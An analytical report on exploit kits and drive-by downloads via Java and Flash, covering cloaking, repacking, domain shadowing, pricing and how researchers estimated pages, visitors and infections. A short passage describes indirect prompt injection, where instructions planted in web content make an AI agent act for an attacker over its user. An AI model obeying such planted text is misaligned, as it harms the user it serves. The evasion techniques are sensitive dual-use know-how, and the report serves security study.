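# Exploit kits, the scale of drive-by attacks on Java and Flash, and what they suggest about attacks on AI agents

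## Drive-by downloads, browser plugins and what has to be estimated

A drive-by download installs malware when a browser loads a web page, without a click or any consent from the user. From about 2010 to 2016, criminals ran many of these attacks with exploit kits, packages of attack software that they bought or rented. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of the machine running it. Each kit contained several, mostly for flaws in two browser plugins, Java and Adobe's Flash Player. Security companies and academic researchers documented these attacks extensively, and their records can be used to estimate how much harm follows when a criminal business grows up around a feature with a publicly known weakness.

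Drive-by downloads took over from worms such as Code Red and Blaster, which spread in the early 2000s by connecting directly to Windows machines over the network. Microsoft responded with a firewall that Windows XP switched on by default, and attackers moved to the browser, as Securelist's *Drive-by Downloads. The Web Under Siege* recounts. The firewall blocked uninvited incoming connections but let in replies to connections the browser had opened. In June 2004 attackers planted code on a number of Windows web servers, and people picked up a program that recorded their keystrokes just by viewing the pages in Internet Explorer.

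### What a browser plugin was

A browser plugin was a separate program, usually from another company, that the browser started when a page contained something it could not display by itself. Netscape, which made one of the first popular browsers, defined an interface for plugins in the 1990s, and other browsers adopted it. This interface was the first standard way to extend a browser, according to Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), and much of the web's video and audio first reached a wide audience through it.

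Flash ran animations, games and above all video. Browsers had no built-in video player and the web had no common video format, so site owners settled on Flash, as How-To Geek's *Why Browser Plug-ins Are Going Away and What’s Replacing Them* explains. Adobe claimed that people watched more than 80% of online videos worldwide with its technology, eWeek reported. Java let a page deliver a small program, called an applet, that ran on the visitor's machine. According to a report by the antivirus company Symantec, covered in Softpedia's *Bad, Bad Browser Plug-ins*, some public websites and company intranets did not work without a plugin, and many browsers came with several already installed.

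The result was a very large installed base. Adobe's *Flash Player penetration* reports a September 2009 survey of eight rich countries by the research firm Millward Brown, which found Flash on 99.0% of internet-connected PCs and Java on 80.0%. Adobe had an interest in a high figure, and a contributor quoted in Slashdot's *Is Flash Really On 99% of Net Devices?* objected that its 99% claim rested on a survey of only 4,600 people and a two-year-old forecast of the number of PCs. The sample was large enough, since a random sample of 4,600 would estimate a share near 99% to within about 0.3 percentage points. But it may not have been random, and may have missed office machines and Linux users. The forecast may also have been wrong, and any error in the number of PCs would cause a proportional error in the estimated number of exposed machines.

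The figures for Java vary more. The journalist Brian Krebs, writing on Krebs on Security (2010), estimated that Java was on more than 85% of PCs. Oracle's *Learn About Java Technology*, an undated page from the company that took over Java in 2010, claims 89% of desktops in the United States and 97% in enterprises. These figures cover different populations and years, and 70% to 90% is a reasonable range for an estimate.

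Far fewer people used Java in the browser than had it installed. When Google engineer Justin Schuh announced the end of plugin support in Chrome, he reported that the share of Chrome users who launched Java in a month had fallen from 8.9% in September 2013 to 3.7% in October 2014 (Schuh 2014). One reason people had Java in the browser without using it there, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Krebs's article, is that the installer connected it to the browser automatically, even for someone who wanted it only for an office program. The number of people who had Java mattered more to attackers than the number who used it, because where a browser ran plugins without asking, a malicious page could start Java on a machine whose owner had never knowingly used it.

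### Why security people expected more flaws

A flaw in a plugin such as Flash or Java exposed nearly everyone, not just the users of one browser. Symantec (2011) gave this reach across browsers and operating systems as one reason Java appealed to attackers. Plugins also ran with privileged access to the machine, as CIO's *Chrome will block NPAPI plug-ins over stability, security concerns* noted, so an attacker who took over a plugin controlled much more than one web page. Meanwhile, Microsoft and the browser makers had gotten better at fixing their own products. Gerry Egan, a Symantec director, told reporters that the weakness was now often in the plugins, according to eWeek's *Symantec Reports Targeted Threats, Mobile Attacks Increased in 2010*.

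Counts of newly reported flaws pointed the same way. In *A Rise in Java Vulnerabilities*, written for Symantec, Ahmad (2010) reported 17 for Java in 2007, 45 in 2008 and 84 in 2009, with around 30 more in the first months of 2010. Java's share of all plugin flaws rose from 11% in 2008 to 26% in 2009, then fell to 17% in 2010. These counts partly reflect how much attention Java received, since a flaw is listed only after someone has looked for it and reported it, so a fivefold rise in reports need not mean that Java became five times as dangerous. Flash also had a reputation for poor security. In 2010, Steve Jobs defended Apple's commercial decision to keep Flash off its mobile devices by citing Symantec's assessment that Flash had one of the worst security records of 2009, as IT Pro's *Jobs blog claims Adobe’s Flash ‘falls short’* reported.

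The advice officials gave users is stronger evidence. On January 10, 2013, the US government's computer emergency team issued an alert about a Java flaw that attackers were already using, *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* (now archived by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency). Four days later the team added Oracle's fix, update 11 of Java 7, but still advised people to consider disabling Java in their browsers, partly because "new Java vulnerabilities are likely to be discovered". More were soon found, and the team repeated the warning word for word on February 1, with update 13, in CISA's *Oracle Java Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2013), and on February 20, with update 15, in another CISA alert of the same title (2013).

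The February 1 Java release alone closed 50 holes, according to Krebs on Security's *Critical Java Update Fixes 50 Security Holes* (2013). Krebs quoted an analyst who had counted 84 flaws since the release of Java 7, of which 66 were also in Java 6 and 40 in Java 5, so going back to an older version still left users exposed. Cluley reported in *Unless it is absolutely necessary to run Java in web browsers* that a Carnegie Mellon University team sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security advised switching Java off in the browser unless it was absolutely necessary, even after installing the January update.

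Java and Flash thus belonged to a known-weak feature class, a kind of software feature that companies ship because users and websites depend on it, even though people expect new exploitable flaws to keep appearing in it.

### One visit to an ordinary site

In the weeks before the Super Bowl in early 2007, attackers broke into the website of the host venue, Miami's Dolphin Stadium, and added a short piece of JavaScript to it. According to Securelist, the script made a visitor's browser contact a third-party server, which tried to exploit two flaws in Microsoft software. The page looked normal, and the visitor noticed nothing whether or not the attack worked. It failed on Windows machines that had Microsoft's fixes for both flaws. On machines without them, it installed a Trojan, a malicious program that runs out of the user's sight and in this case gave the attacker full access to the computer.

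Malware that arrives in this way is called the payload. It is separate from the exploit, which only gives the attacker access to the computer, and the same exploit could deliver almost any payload. Later in 2007 attackers compromised the Bank of India's site, and visitors received an email worm, two programs for downloading more malware, three backdoors and two rootkits (software that hides other software from the user).

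Attacks with kits followed the same course with more steps. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012), a study of the trade, describes them. A victim visits a hacked page, and the browser passes through a chain of intermediate pages that hide the address of the last one. On that last page, the kit examines the browser, operating system and plugins and picks an exploit to match. If the exploit succeeds, the kit installs whatever payload its customer has supplied. The hacked page could be on a reputable site with heavy traffic, so avoiding dubious websites offered little protection. In one case it was on mysql.com, the home of a widely used database program and then among the thousand most visited sites in the world.

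### Patches and the patch gap

One of the two stadium visitors had a patched machine and the other did not. A patch is an update from a software maker that fixes a flaw, and the patch gap is the time between its release and its installation on a given machine. Most victims of drive-by downloads were infected during this gap. Securelist found that nearly all the exploits in circulation used flaws that already had a patch. It also cited an estimate from Secunia, a company that tracked software flaws, that about a third of installed desktop applications had such a flaw.

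Java is an example of how such a gap arose. In October 2010 Microsoft reported that attacks on three Java flaws had risen from hundreds of thousands a quarter to millions, although patches for all three had been available for some time. Krebs thought few people knew they had Java. Java's updater checked for new versions once a month by default, so computers took about two weeks on average to detect a new patch, and the user still had to install it.

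A reader's comment under the same article quotes the security firm Trusteer on one patch that month. More than a week after its release, 68% of internet users were still at risk, 73% of internet computers had Java, and only 7% had applied the patch. The 7% is a share of the computers with Java. Dividing 68 by 73 gives the other 93%, which had Java but not the patch. Someone who took the 93% for a share of all computers would overstate the exposed population by more than a third.

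A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix, so even a fully updated machine is exposed. Symantec counted 14 zero-days in 2010 against 6,253 new vulnerabilities, or about one in 450. The share of attacks that used zero-days could be very different, since attackers can use a single flaw in millions of attempts. The term was also used more loosely. The web security company ScanSafe classed 31% of malware threats in September 2008 as zero-day, and Securelist repeats that figure in the same article that calls attacks on unpatchable flaws rare. ScanSafe was probably counting malware that antivirus products did not yet recognise, and such malware can arrive through a very old flaw.

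### The estimate as a chain

To estimate the harm from drive-by downloads over some period, let P be the number of malicious pages, V the number of visitors who reached them, I the number of infections and L the total loss. Then

L = P × (V / P) × (I / V) × (L / I)

The factors on the right are the number of malicious pages, the average number of visitors to each, the infection rate and the average loss per infection. The equation is true by definition, because everything except L cancels. But no single observer measured all four factors. Search engines could count pages, network operators could count visitors, and criminals could count infections. An estimator has to take each factor from a different observer, and the terms cancel only if the observers counted the same things.

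*All Your iFrames Point to Us* (Provos and Monrose, 2008) reported that Google had found over 3 million malicious addresses in ten months and that about 1.3% of search queries returned at least one. Neither figure measures visitors, since a person who sees a link in search results has not yet followed it. Grier and colleagues cite a success rate of 9% to 14% for Blackhole, a leading exploit kit, based on screenshots of its control panel, and they call this evidence anecdotal. The panel could count only browsers that reached the kit. At least one supplier of victims, the Russian service Traffbiz, sent only visitors from Russia to Blackhole and showed everyone else a normal advertisement. If a quarter of a hacked site's visitors reached the kit, applying a 10% rate to all of them would give four times the true number of infections.

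An error in one factor carries through to the final estimate. With invented numbers, 10,000 pages with 500 visitors each, an infection rate of 10% and a loss of $20 per infection give a total loss of $10 million. If every factor is actually twice as high, the loss is $160 million, and if every factor is half as high, it is $625,000. Errors seldom all run in the same direction, and independent ones partly offset each other, so four independent errors, each typically of a factor of two, give a typical combined error of about a factor of four. Because that range is still wide, a precise figure for one factor adds little while another is a guess, and improving the least certain factor narrows the estimate most.

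Averages can also mislead, because a few busy pages can account for most of V and a sample of typical pages will miss them. Grier and colleagues found that the domains serving exploits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, which suggests that each had very few victims, yet hacked popular pages exposed thousands of people.

Each factor also changed from year to year, and a trend in one is of little use for estimating the total. Symantec recorded 93% more web-based attacks per day in 2010 than in 2009. If the infection rate had halved that year, infections would have fallen slightly, because 1.93 × 0.5 is 0.965. Patching, new browser defences and the attackers' move from Java to Flash all affected the infection rate, while the trade in hacked sites and web traffic affected the number of visitors.

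The same estimate now matters for AI agents, which read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers and act on a user's behalf. An attacker can place instructions in this material that the agent follows instead of its user's, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reported that the company's defences had lowered the success rate of such attacks, but described the problem as one that nobody can "solve" and move on from.

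## How exploit kits worked and who was paid

An exploit kit was a web application that ran on a server. Most authors wrote their kits in PHP, a common language for websites, and kept the kits' records in a database. A kit's operator, meaning whoever ran it, was often the author's customer. The kit had a large influence on the infection rate in the estimate.

### From visitor to infection

Operators brought people to a kit by hacking legitimate sites, sending spam with links, manipulating search results and placing malicious advertisements. Sophos' *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit* describes an attack on the advice site eHow in April 2015. Attackers altered one of the site's scripts so that it loaded another script from optimizelys.com, an address one letter longer than that of Optimizely, a real web analytics company. That script opened a frame in the page, which sent the browser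 to Angler, the leading kit of that year. Within days other sites had the same redirect, but there it led to a rival kit, Nuclear. The same people were probably supplying victims to both.

Most sites that sent visitors to a kit did so only briefly. In *Threat Spotlight*, a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, Biasini (2015) counted more than 15,000 sites that directed people to Angler in July 2015, 99.8% of which appeared fewer than ten times in his data. They included hundreds of major news, property and entertainment sites, and an obituary in a small American newspaper.

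When a browser reached the kit's landing page, the kit profiled it. Every request includes the browser's name and version, the operating system, the preferred language and usually the page the visitor came from. The visitor's IP address indicates their country. In *PExy*, De Maio, Kapravelos and colleagues studied the source code of more than 50 kits from 37 families, and all of them profiled visitors. The request does not list plugins, so most kits also sent a script that read the plugin versions and returned them to the server.

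The kit then compared the versions with its stock of exploits. *Exploit kit explosion* (Davis, 2010) reported an average of eight exploits per kit, with 11 to 17 in the largest. By 2014 five to seven was typical, according to *Kizzle* (Stock, Livshits and Zorn). Angler did not attack components that a visitor lacked, and some kits let the operator set the order in which to try the exploits. Kit authors also dropped most old exploits, because security products spotted them easily and a detected attack could get the whole server blocked.

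Operators uploaded their malware to the kit through password-protected web pages. Blackhole and some other kits let them set up different attacks for different groups of victims, such as one malicious program for people in the United States and another for those in Russia.

The same password-protected pages served as a control panel, showing how many visitors had arrived, from which countries and with which browsers, and how often each exploit had worked. Many published infection rates come from these panels, which are easy to misread. Davis shows one from a kit called Fragus, on which an exploit for AOL's Winamp software had a 100% success rate. An exploit for a Windows flaw from 2006 succeeded in 37.5% of attempts but caused more infections than any other. The panel recorded few infections in total, and each exploit's rate covered only the machines on which the kit had tried it, so the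 100% figure is almost useless for estimating the infection rate among all visitors. Davis put the average success rate of a kit at around 20%, if it was up to date and reached the right victims. The 9% to 14% reported for Blackhole is lower, perhaps because not every operator met those conditions.

### Cloaking

Operators wanted to hide their attacks from security researchers and search engines, and they gained nothing by attacking machines they could not infect. Kits therefore showed the attack only to likely victims, a practice called cloaking. Other visitors, such as those with no vulnerable software or from countries the operator was not targeting, got a harmless page. In most of the 30 kits that Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues examined in *EKHUNTER*, this page was named 404.php, after the error code for a missing page.

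Kits also turned away visitors who looked like researchers. Many attacked each IP address only once and sent returning visitors to a site such as Google, so a researcher who went back saw nothing wrong. Some operators kept lists of addresses that regularly visited hostile sites, and some kits included such a list in the installer. One Angler server refused connections from 75 consecutive ranges of 65,536 addresses each, about 4.9 million addresses. Some kits also withheld the attack when the request did not name a previous page, because automated scanners often open an address directly. Angler searched the visitor's disk for signs of security software or of a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which researchers run malware safely. By September 2014, three of the four kits that Stock and colleagues studied contained identical code for detecting antivirus products and stopped the attack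 if they found one.

Cloaking made malicious pages hard to count. Researchers mostly looked for them with honeyclients, automated browsers that open a suspicious page and check for signs of infection. A honeyclient with the wrong software, address or history received the harmless page and classified the site as safe. Even when it received an attack, it usually received only one of the kit's exploits.

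De Maio and colleagues built a program, PExy, to find out what a visitor had to look like to receive each exploit. It reads a kit's source code, traces every decision that depends on information from the visitor, and works out which values lead to each outcome. A honeyclient can then return to the kit many times, presenting a different browser and plugins each time. For the kits in their collection, PExy generated the inputs needed to retrieve 279 exploits, including variants. PExy needs the source code, which researchers could get only when a kit leaked or the police seized a server, and the team could only partly decode its copies of Blackhole, so the results describe leaked kits best. They still show that a scan with a single browser configuration gives a lower bound on the number of malicious pages, and that the shortfall depends on which browser and plugins the scanner imitates.

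### Repacking

Antivirus products recognise much malicious code by its signature, a pattern found in known attacks. Kit authors avoided a match by wrapping their code in a packer, an outer layer that scrambles the attack and unscrambles it when the browser runs the page. They changed the packer to make the same attack look new.

Stock and colleagues followed the Nuclear exploit kit for three months in the summer of 2014 and compared its packed code with the code inside. They counted 13 small changes to the packer, mostly new ways of disguising a single command, and only one altered how the packer worked. The code inside changed twice. The kit's author added a check for antivirus software on July 29, apparently copied from a rival kit called RIG, and added a new exploit on August 27. The author removed nothing in that time.

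Small changes like these could defeat a signature for days. One commercial antivirus product recognised Angler by a single piece of text in its page. On August 13, 2014, Angler's author moved that text into the packed part, and the product missed many copies of the kit until about August 19. An author could make such a change in minutes and test it against antivirus scanners before releasing it. The antivirus company then had to find a sample of the new version and write a signature that did not also block harmless pages.

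Stock and colleagues built Kizzle to shorten that delay. It groups samples by similarity, unpacks them, matches each group to a known kit and writes a signature automatically. This worked because kit authors reused the code inside the packer. In a four-week test on four kits, Kizzle missed fewer than 5% of attacks and raised false alarms on less than 0.03% of samples. The team acknowledged that attackers could test new versions against Kizzle's signatures too, so its performance might have fallen once they began to do that.

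Angler went further and built its pages and exploit files anew for each visitor. Biasini collected almost 3,000 distinct exploit files in July 2015 and found only 6% of them on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products at once. He took this as a sign of poor antivirus protection, but a file made for one visitor would be missing from VirusTotal simply because nobody else had received it. He also found that fewer than ten products usually detected the files VirusTotal did have, which is better evidence of poor protection.

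### Rotating domains and Angler's proxies

Browsers and security products block addresses that appear on blacklists, so operators changed addresses often. The CRiMEPACK kit checked eight public blacklists and alerted its operator when the operator's site appeared on one. Angler's operators obtained many of their addresses through a technique that Cisco Talos named domain shadowing. They broke into the accounts of people who owned legitimate domains and added subdomains, such as abc.example.com, that pointed to their own servers. Talos found examples dating back to 2011, but more than 75% of the activity came after December 2014. According to eWeek's *Domain Shadowing Attack Vector Lands in Angler Exploit Kit* (2015), the technique had affected 10,000 domains by March 2015, most of them connected to the registrar GoDaddy.

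Sophos and Nominet, which manages the UK's domain names, traced one such hacked account through a day in February 2015. At ten in the morning a single source sent a small number of test queries to the new subdomains. Large bursts of visitors followed, and the attackers switched between three of the owner's domains, using each only briefly. In other attacks, Angler's redirects contained six-character codes, which Sophos thought identified the supplier who had sent each visitor, most likely for statistics and payment.

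Angler ran on one exploit server hidden behind many disposable proxies, which were servers that only forwarded requests from victims' browsers and returned the replies. If a hosting company shut down a proxy, the operators lost little, because they could set up another with ordinary web-server software and the exploit server remained hidden. A proxy lasted about a day on average, and operators often moved on to the next IP address in the same range. A separate monitoring server checked that the proxies were running, collected their visitor logs and deleted the originals.

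Biasini learned this from copies of servers and records of network traffic that the hosting company Limestone Networks provided. The operators had bought servers there with stolen credit cards, which cost Limestone about $10,000 a month. Because of this layout, a count of attacking servers is mostly a count of proxies, and a single operator could account for a large share of them. The count is also uncertain, because Biasini says in one passage that the monitoring server contacted 280 addresses in 30 days and in others that it monitored 147 proxies. He used the lower number to estimate Angler's revenue.

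### From licences to rented servers

Exploit kits date back at least to MPack in 2006. Authors at first sold them for a single fee, and the buyer had to set up a server and run the kit. Microsoft, as quoted by Stock and colleagues, said the early kits required considerable technical expertise, which limited their appeal. In 2010, when Davis surveyed the market, kits sold for a few hundred dollars or more.

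Blackhole, released in August of that year, was meant for novices. Its author, who used the nickname Paunch, licensed it to customers with their own servers and rented it to everyone else. Renters got a server with the kit already installed, a domain name and customer support, and they only had to upload their malware and send visitors to the server. The table shows what kits and related services cost, based on Blackhole's price list as reproduced by Szappanos (2012), KrebsOnSecurity's reporting on Paunch's other services, and the prices Grier and colleagues collected for web traffic and for Phoenix, another popular kit.

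| What the customer bought | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix licence for one domain, November 2009 | $400 | Grier and colleagues |
| The same licence for versions current in 2012 | from $2,200 | Grier and colleagues |
| Blackhole licence for 3, 6 or 12 months | $700, $1,000 or $1,500 | Szappanos |
| Blackhole server for 24 hours, 1 week or 4 weeks | $50, $200 or $500 | Szappanos |
| Disguising malware from antivirus products, for Blackhole renters | $50 a month | KrebsOnSecurity |
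| Cool, Paunch's more exclusive kit | $10,000 a month | KrebsOnSecurity |
| A thousand visits of any quality | $0.80 to $3.00 | Grier and colleagues |
| A thousand visits from Russia | $1.60 | Grier and colleagues |

Grier and colleagues give a different price for the shortest Blackhole rental, $50 for an hour, and say they cannot explain why a month cost only ten times as much. The hour is probably a mistake, because the seller's own list gives $50 for a 24-hour test, and a mailing-list post by Heberlein (2012), *BlackHole 2.0*, quotes the news site Ars Technica as giving $50 for one day. At $50 a day, a month of daily rentals would cost about $1,500, so the monthly price of $500 was a discount of about two thirds, which is less surprising.

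Renting a kit at $500 a month came to $6,000 a year, compared with $1,500 for a year's licence. The extra $4,500 covered the server, the domain and the work of keeping both running, and some customers evidently thought that was worth paying for.

The rent was still small compared with the cost of getting visitors. According to Heberlein's post, Blackhole charged renters more if their traffic exceeded 70,000 hits a day. A renter who used that whole allowance for 31 days would receive about 2.2 million hits for $500, or 23 cents per thousand. One visitor can produce several hits, so the rent per thousand visitors was higher, about $1.15 if each produced five. The traffic cost another $0.80 to $3.00, for a total of roughly $1 to $4 per thousand visitors. If 10% of visitors were infected, each infected machine would cost 1 to 4 cents.

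That estimate is probably too low for most customers. The traffic prices are what middlemen paid website owners, so anyone who bought visitors from a middleman would have paid more. Kits may also have infected fewer than 10% of visitors from cheap traffic. A renter who received only 5,000 hits a day would have paid more than $3 per thousand for the server alone. Still, the calculation suggests that exploitation was not the expensive part of a large campaign.

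### Who did what

Grier and colleagues call this business exploit-as-a-service. Criminals rented out the ability to break into computers, and customers brought their own malware, their own visitors or both. Different people specialised in breaking into computers and in making money from them. Some found flaws and wrote exploits, kit authors packaged the exploits and sold access to them, traffic sellers supplied visitors, and malware owners profited from the infected computers.

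Paunch bought many of his exploits from others. KrebsOnSecurity reported that he worked with a broker who had announced a budget of $100,000 for new zero-days. The newest exploits went into Cool. A researcher known as Kafeine told KrebsOnSecurity that exploits seemed to appear in Blackhole as soon as their use in Cool became public. The Register (2013) reported that Cool was the first to use a Java flaw in mid-November 2012, and Blackhole added it later. It also reported that Blackhole followed Cool by about a week in using a Windows flaw that the espionage program Duqu had exploited first.

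Paunch could thus charge for the same exploit twice, first at a high price while few people knew about it and then at a low price to Blackhole's many customers. Cool cost 20 times as much as a month on a Blackhole server. If buyers were rational, Cool's customers expected to earn far more from a period of secrecy than Blackhole's did, perhaps because their malware was more profitable or their targets patched faster. This is a guess that no published figure for Cool's infection rate supports.

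Traffic sellers could be ordinary website owners. A service called SellMeYourTraffic offered to buy visits from anyone, including pop-up windows and accidental clicks, and sent the visitors to Blackhole without telling the sellers. Customers of some of these services supplied only a malicious program and paid for installations, while the service bought the traffic, rented the kit and infected the machines. Grier and colleagues call these Traffic-PPI (pay-per-install) services.

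Other businesses sold support to kit operators. According to Eshete and colleagues, AVHide.com charged $150 a month to help customers get their malware past antivirus products, and Scanforyou.net charged for each file it checked. Malware owners could also resell the machines they had infected by installing a dropper, a program that fetched other criminals' malware for a fee. Several people could therefore make money from one infected computer, so adding up every participant's income would count some of the same money twice.

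The division of labour shows in the malware. Grier and colleagues found that a handful of kits distributed at least 32 families of malware, including programs that stole bank passwords, sent spam or sold fake antivirus software. If every malware author had still written their own exploits, there would probably have been many more exploit packages, each distributing fewer families.

### Weaknesses in the kits

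Exploit kits were often insecure themselves. Over two years, Eshete and colleagues collected 30 kits from mailing lists where security researchers exchange samples. They searched the kits' server code and found more than 180 flaws in 16 of them. Their software could also automatically generate working attacks on 6 of those 16.

An investigator with legal authority could use such an attack to read a kit's infection statistics, change its settings, or run code on the operator's own computer and perhaps learn who the operator was. The statistics would also give researchers direct counts of visitors and infections, which they otherwise know mainly from screenshots. However, the team tested copies in a laboratory, and operators might have been using newer versions, so the result does not mean that the police could have entered a fifth of the kits in use.

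At least one real kit server was probably hacked. A copy of Blackhole appeared on criminal forums in May 2011, and the folder where customers uploaded their malware contained a program for controlling hacked websites. The administrator's password was so common that a standard password-cracking program found it in about 310 milliseconds. Szappanos concluded from the files that an attacker had guessed the password, uploaded the program and used it to copy the kit.

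No flood of imitations followed, though security experts had expected one. Paunch had encrypted most of the code with a commercial product that also replaced function names with meaningless strings, which made the code very hard to read or modify. Only nine of the 55 kits that Szappanos examined had any encryption of this kind. Blackhole's encryption also enforced the licence, since the code ran only on servers that Paunch had approved. The leaked copy listed 28 approved servers, while the other kits for which Szappanos found such a list had between one and three. He took this as a sign of Blackhole's success, but it is weak evidence because the list gives the number of servers for one copy, not the number of customers using them.

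### One author's update for every customer

Once exploits were for sale, the number of attackers no longer depended on how many people could write one. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could use attacks that others had written, and the kit's author kept them current. Paunch released ten versions of Blackhole between August 2010 and September 2012, gave licence holders the updates free, and did not raise his prices in those two years. Version 2.0 had 16 improvements to the control panel, Softpedia reported, and added Windows 8 and mobile phones to the statistics.

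New exploits also spread between competing kits. Davis found that several leading kits added an exploit for one Java flaw within 30 days of its first use in a kit. He believed that their authors were competing for customers and guarded their exploits closely. De Maio and colleagues found nearly identical source code in some kits and concluded that the same person had written them or that criminals had copied one another. Both may be right, because Davis compared the flaws that kits attacked, while De Maio and colleagues compared the code of kits that researchers had obtained and other criminals may also have been able to copy.

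In July 2015, Angler's operators added exploits for two Flash zero-days that had leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. Biasini recorded the month's highest peaks in requests to Angler at that point, while the number of IP addresses serving the kit stayed about the same. This single update let the operators attack more people without adding servers.

Shared updates also make a sample of campaigns less informative. Fifty campaigns that rent Blackhole in the same week use the same exploits, so their infection rates tend to rise and fall together. Their traffic differs, but they provide little more information about the strength of the exploits than one campaign would. A rate measured in the week after an update could be much too high for the rest of the year, and adding more Blackhole campaigns from that week would not correct it.

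Customers in turn depended on the author. When Blackhole's alleged operators were arrested in October 2013, its customers had to find another supplier. Sophos recorded several kits sharing the market before Angler dominated it.

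## Counting malicious pages and the people who reached them

The estimate starts with the number of malicious pages, P, and the average number of visitors to each, V / P. Google and several university teams counted pages by opening them in browsers they were willing to infect. Visitors were harder to count because someone who scans a page does not see who else opens it.

### Opening pages on a disposable machine

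*A Crawler-based Study of Spyware in the Web* (Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues, 2006) described an early honeyclient in detail. The team ran Windows XP without service packs in virtual machines and had Internet Explorer 6 open one page after another. Because an ordinary page changes almost nothing outside the browser's own folders, they watched for a new program starting, a file appearing outside those folders, a change to sensitive Windows settings, or a crash. When one of these happened, they scanned the machine for spyware and replaced it with a clean copy.

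Some pages delayed their attack with a timer, so the team ran the virtual machine's clock at fifteen times normal speed. Others attacked only when the visitor left, so the browser went to a harmless page before the test ended. The team left the machines unpatched because most exploits attacked old flaws. The results therefore show how many pages could infect a badly outdated computer, and fewer could have infected a current one.

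A test in May 2005 covered 45,000 pages. When the browser accepted every security prompt, 2,675 pages (5.9%) installed spyware. When it refused every prompt, 690 pages (1.5%) still did. Only those 690 pages performed drive-by downloads in the strict sense, since the others needed somebody to click "yes".

Grier and colleagues later misreported the 5.9% as a share of 18 million pages, as did Nappa, Rafique and Caballero (2013) in *Driving in the Cloud*, a study of the servers behind exploit kits. The 18 million pages came from a separate part of the 2005 study, which looked for infected programs that people might choose to download. Taking 5.9% of 18 million would give more than a million malicious pages, about 400 times the number the team found.

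Of the 45,000 pages, 40,000 came from chosen categories such as games, celebrities and pirated software, so the full set was not a random sample of the web either. The team reached the other 5,000 by following links at random, and only six of those infected a browser that refused every prompt. That is 0.12%, about a thirteenth of the overall rate.

The result also depended heavily on three gaming domains, which supplied 500 of the 690 pages. In October 2005 the team repeated the search with 45,000 newly chosen pages and found 92 that infected a browser refusing every prompt, an apparent fall of 87%. Without the gaming sites, the number fell from 190 to 87, or by about half. Counted by domain, it fell from 16 out of 1,353 to 9 out of 1,420, a difference that could easily be chance. For estimating how common such pages are, 45,000 pages on about 1,400 domains are much closer to 1,400 independent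 observations than to 45,000.

The team also reopened the May pages in October, and only 37 of the 690 still infected a browser that refused every prompt. Some sites were gone, some had changed their content, and others looked the same but no longer attacked. A count collected over several months is therefore much larger than the number of pages malicious on any one day.

### Google's search of the web in 2007

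The Washington team needed about 6 seconds of processor time per page, so one processor would take about 185 years to test a billion pages, and Google's copy of the web held billions. Provos and Monrose describe a Google program that scored about a billion pages a day for signs of hacking, such as a frame in an odd place, scrambled JavaScript or a link to a site already known to deliver malware. The program sent about a million of those pages a day on to a full test. In trials, it caught roughly 60% of malicious pages and wrongly selected about one harmless page in a thousand.

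For the full test, a virtual machine with an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer opened the page and ran for about two minutes. Google called a page malicious if the machine changed in suspicious ways and at least one antivirus engine flagged something the browser had downloaded. Google also tested pages users reported, and several hundred thousand it drew at random from popular pages and from its whole index.

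Between January and October 2007, Google tested 66.5 million URLs and found 3.4 million malicious ones on 181,699 sites. That is about one in 20, which overstates the rate for the web as a whole because a filter had chosen most of the URLs for looking suspicious. Google also tested a random sample of 7.2 million pages. Among those it could sort by subject, about 0.24% of adult pages were malicious, and the rate in other categories was as low as 0.018%.

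The count of 3.4 million malicious pages is probably too low. If the filter missed 40% of malicious pages, the corrected total is about 5.7 million. Another 3.4 million pages changed the machine but set off no antivirus engine, so Google called them suspicious instead of malicious. Many were probably real attacks, since the best of three antivirus products that Google tried recognised on average only 70% of suspicious programs. If all of them were attacks, and the filter missed 40% of such pages too, the total would be about 11 million. Some were probably harmless installers, but the total could still be higher than 11 million, because Google could measure the filter's miss rate only on malicious pages it could recognise.

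Google also measured how often these pages appeared in search results. On average, about 1.3% of search queries returned a malicious URL, and the share rose during the year. Of the million URLs that appeared most often in results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that Google found to be malicious at some point in the ten months. The most popular of these ranked 1,588th.

Estimating visits from the 1.3% requires an assumption about which links people clicked. If each affected results page had one malicious link among ten, and searchers clicked one link at random, about 0.13% of searches, or one in 770, would have led to a malicious page. People click high-ranking results more often, so the true figure depends on where the malicious links ranked.

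### Advertisements

Some malicious code reached a page through its advertising. A website often sold space to an advertising network, which resold it to another network, and any company in the chain could decide what the visitor's browser loaded. Provos and Monrose traced one attack from a Dutch radio station's site through an advertiser in Germany, one in the United States and two in the Netherlands to an exploit site in Austria. The early companies in this chain probably didn't know about the malware.

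To estimate how often malware came through advertisements, they reconstructed the chain of addresses from each malicious page to its malware and checked it for any of 2,000 known advertising networks. Only 2% of the malicious sites delivered malware through advertisements, but those sites made up 12% of the malicious sites' appearances in Google's results. On average, they appeared about 6.7 times as often as the other malicious sites. Because advertisers preferred popular sites, criminals could use advertisements to reach large audiences without hacking the sites themselves.

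Advertising attacks also came in short bursts, since a single advertisement could appear on thousands of sites almost at once and disappear from all of them together. A weekly scan could easily miss a burst, or overstate the usual number of malicious sites if it ran during one.

### Attacks that scans missed

Google's scanners had the cloaking problem too. eWeek's *Google Analyzes Malware Activity for Attackers' Tactics* quotes two Google researchers as saying that in 2008 some domains stopped sending malware to Google's system but still sent it to users. Google then found a way to detect this, and in August 2009 it counted more than 200,000 sites infected by cloaking domains, more than all the malicious sites it had found in ten months of 2007. The increase may come partly from more attacks and partly from better detection, so a trend drawn from Google's yearly counts would mix the two.

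*Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) examined four years of Google's records to see how attackers avoided the company's scanners. According to UMBC's *Google describes challenges in detecting Web-based malware*, some attacks waited until the visitor clicked the mouse, so a virtual machine that only opened the page would not trigger them. These attacks fall just outside the strict definition of a drive-by download because the victim has to click, although the victim does not agree to install anything.

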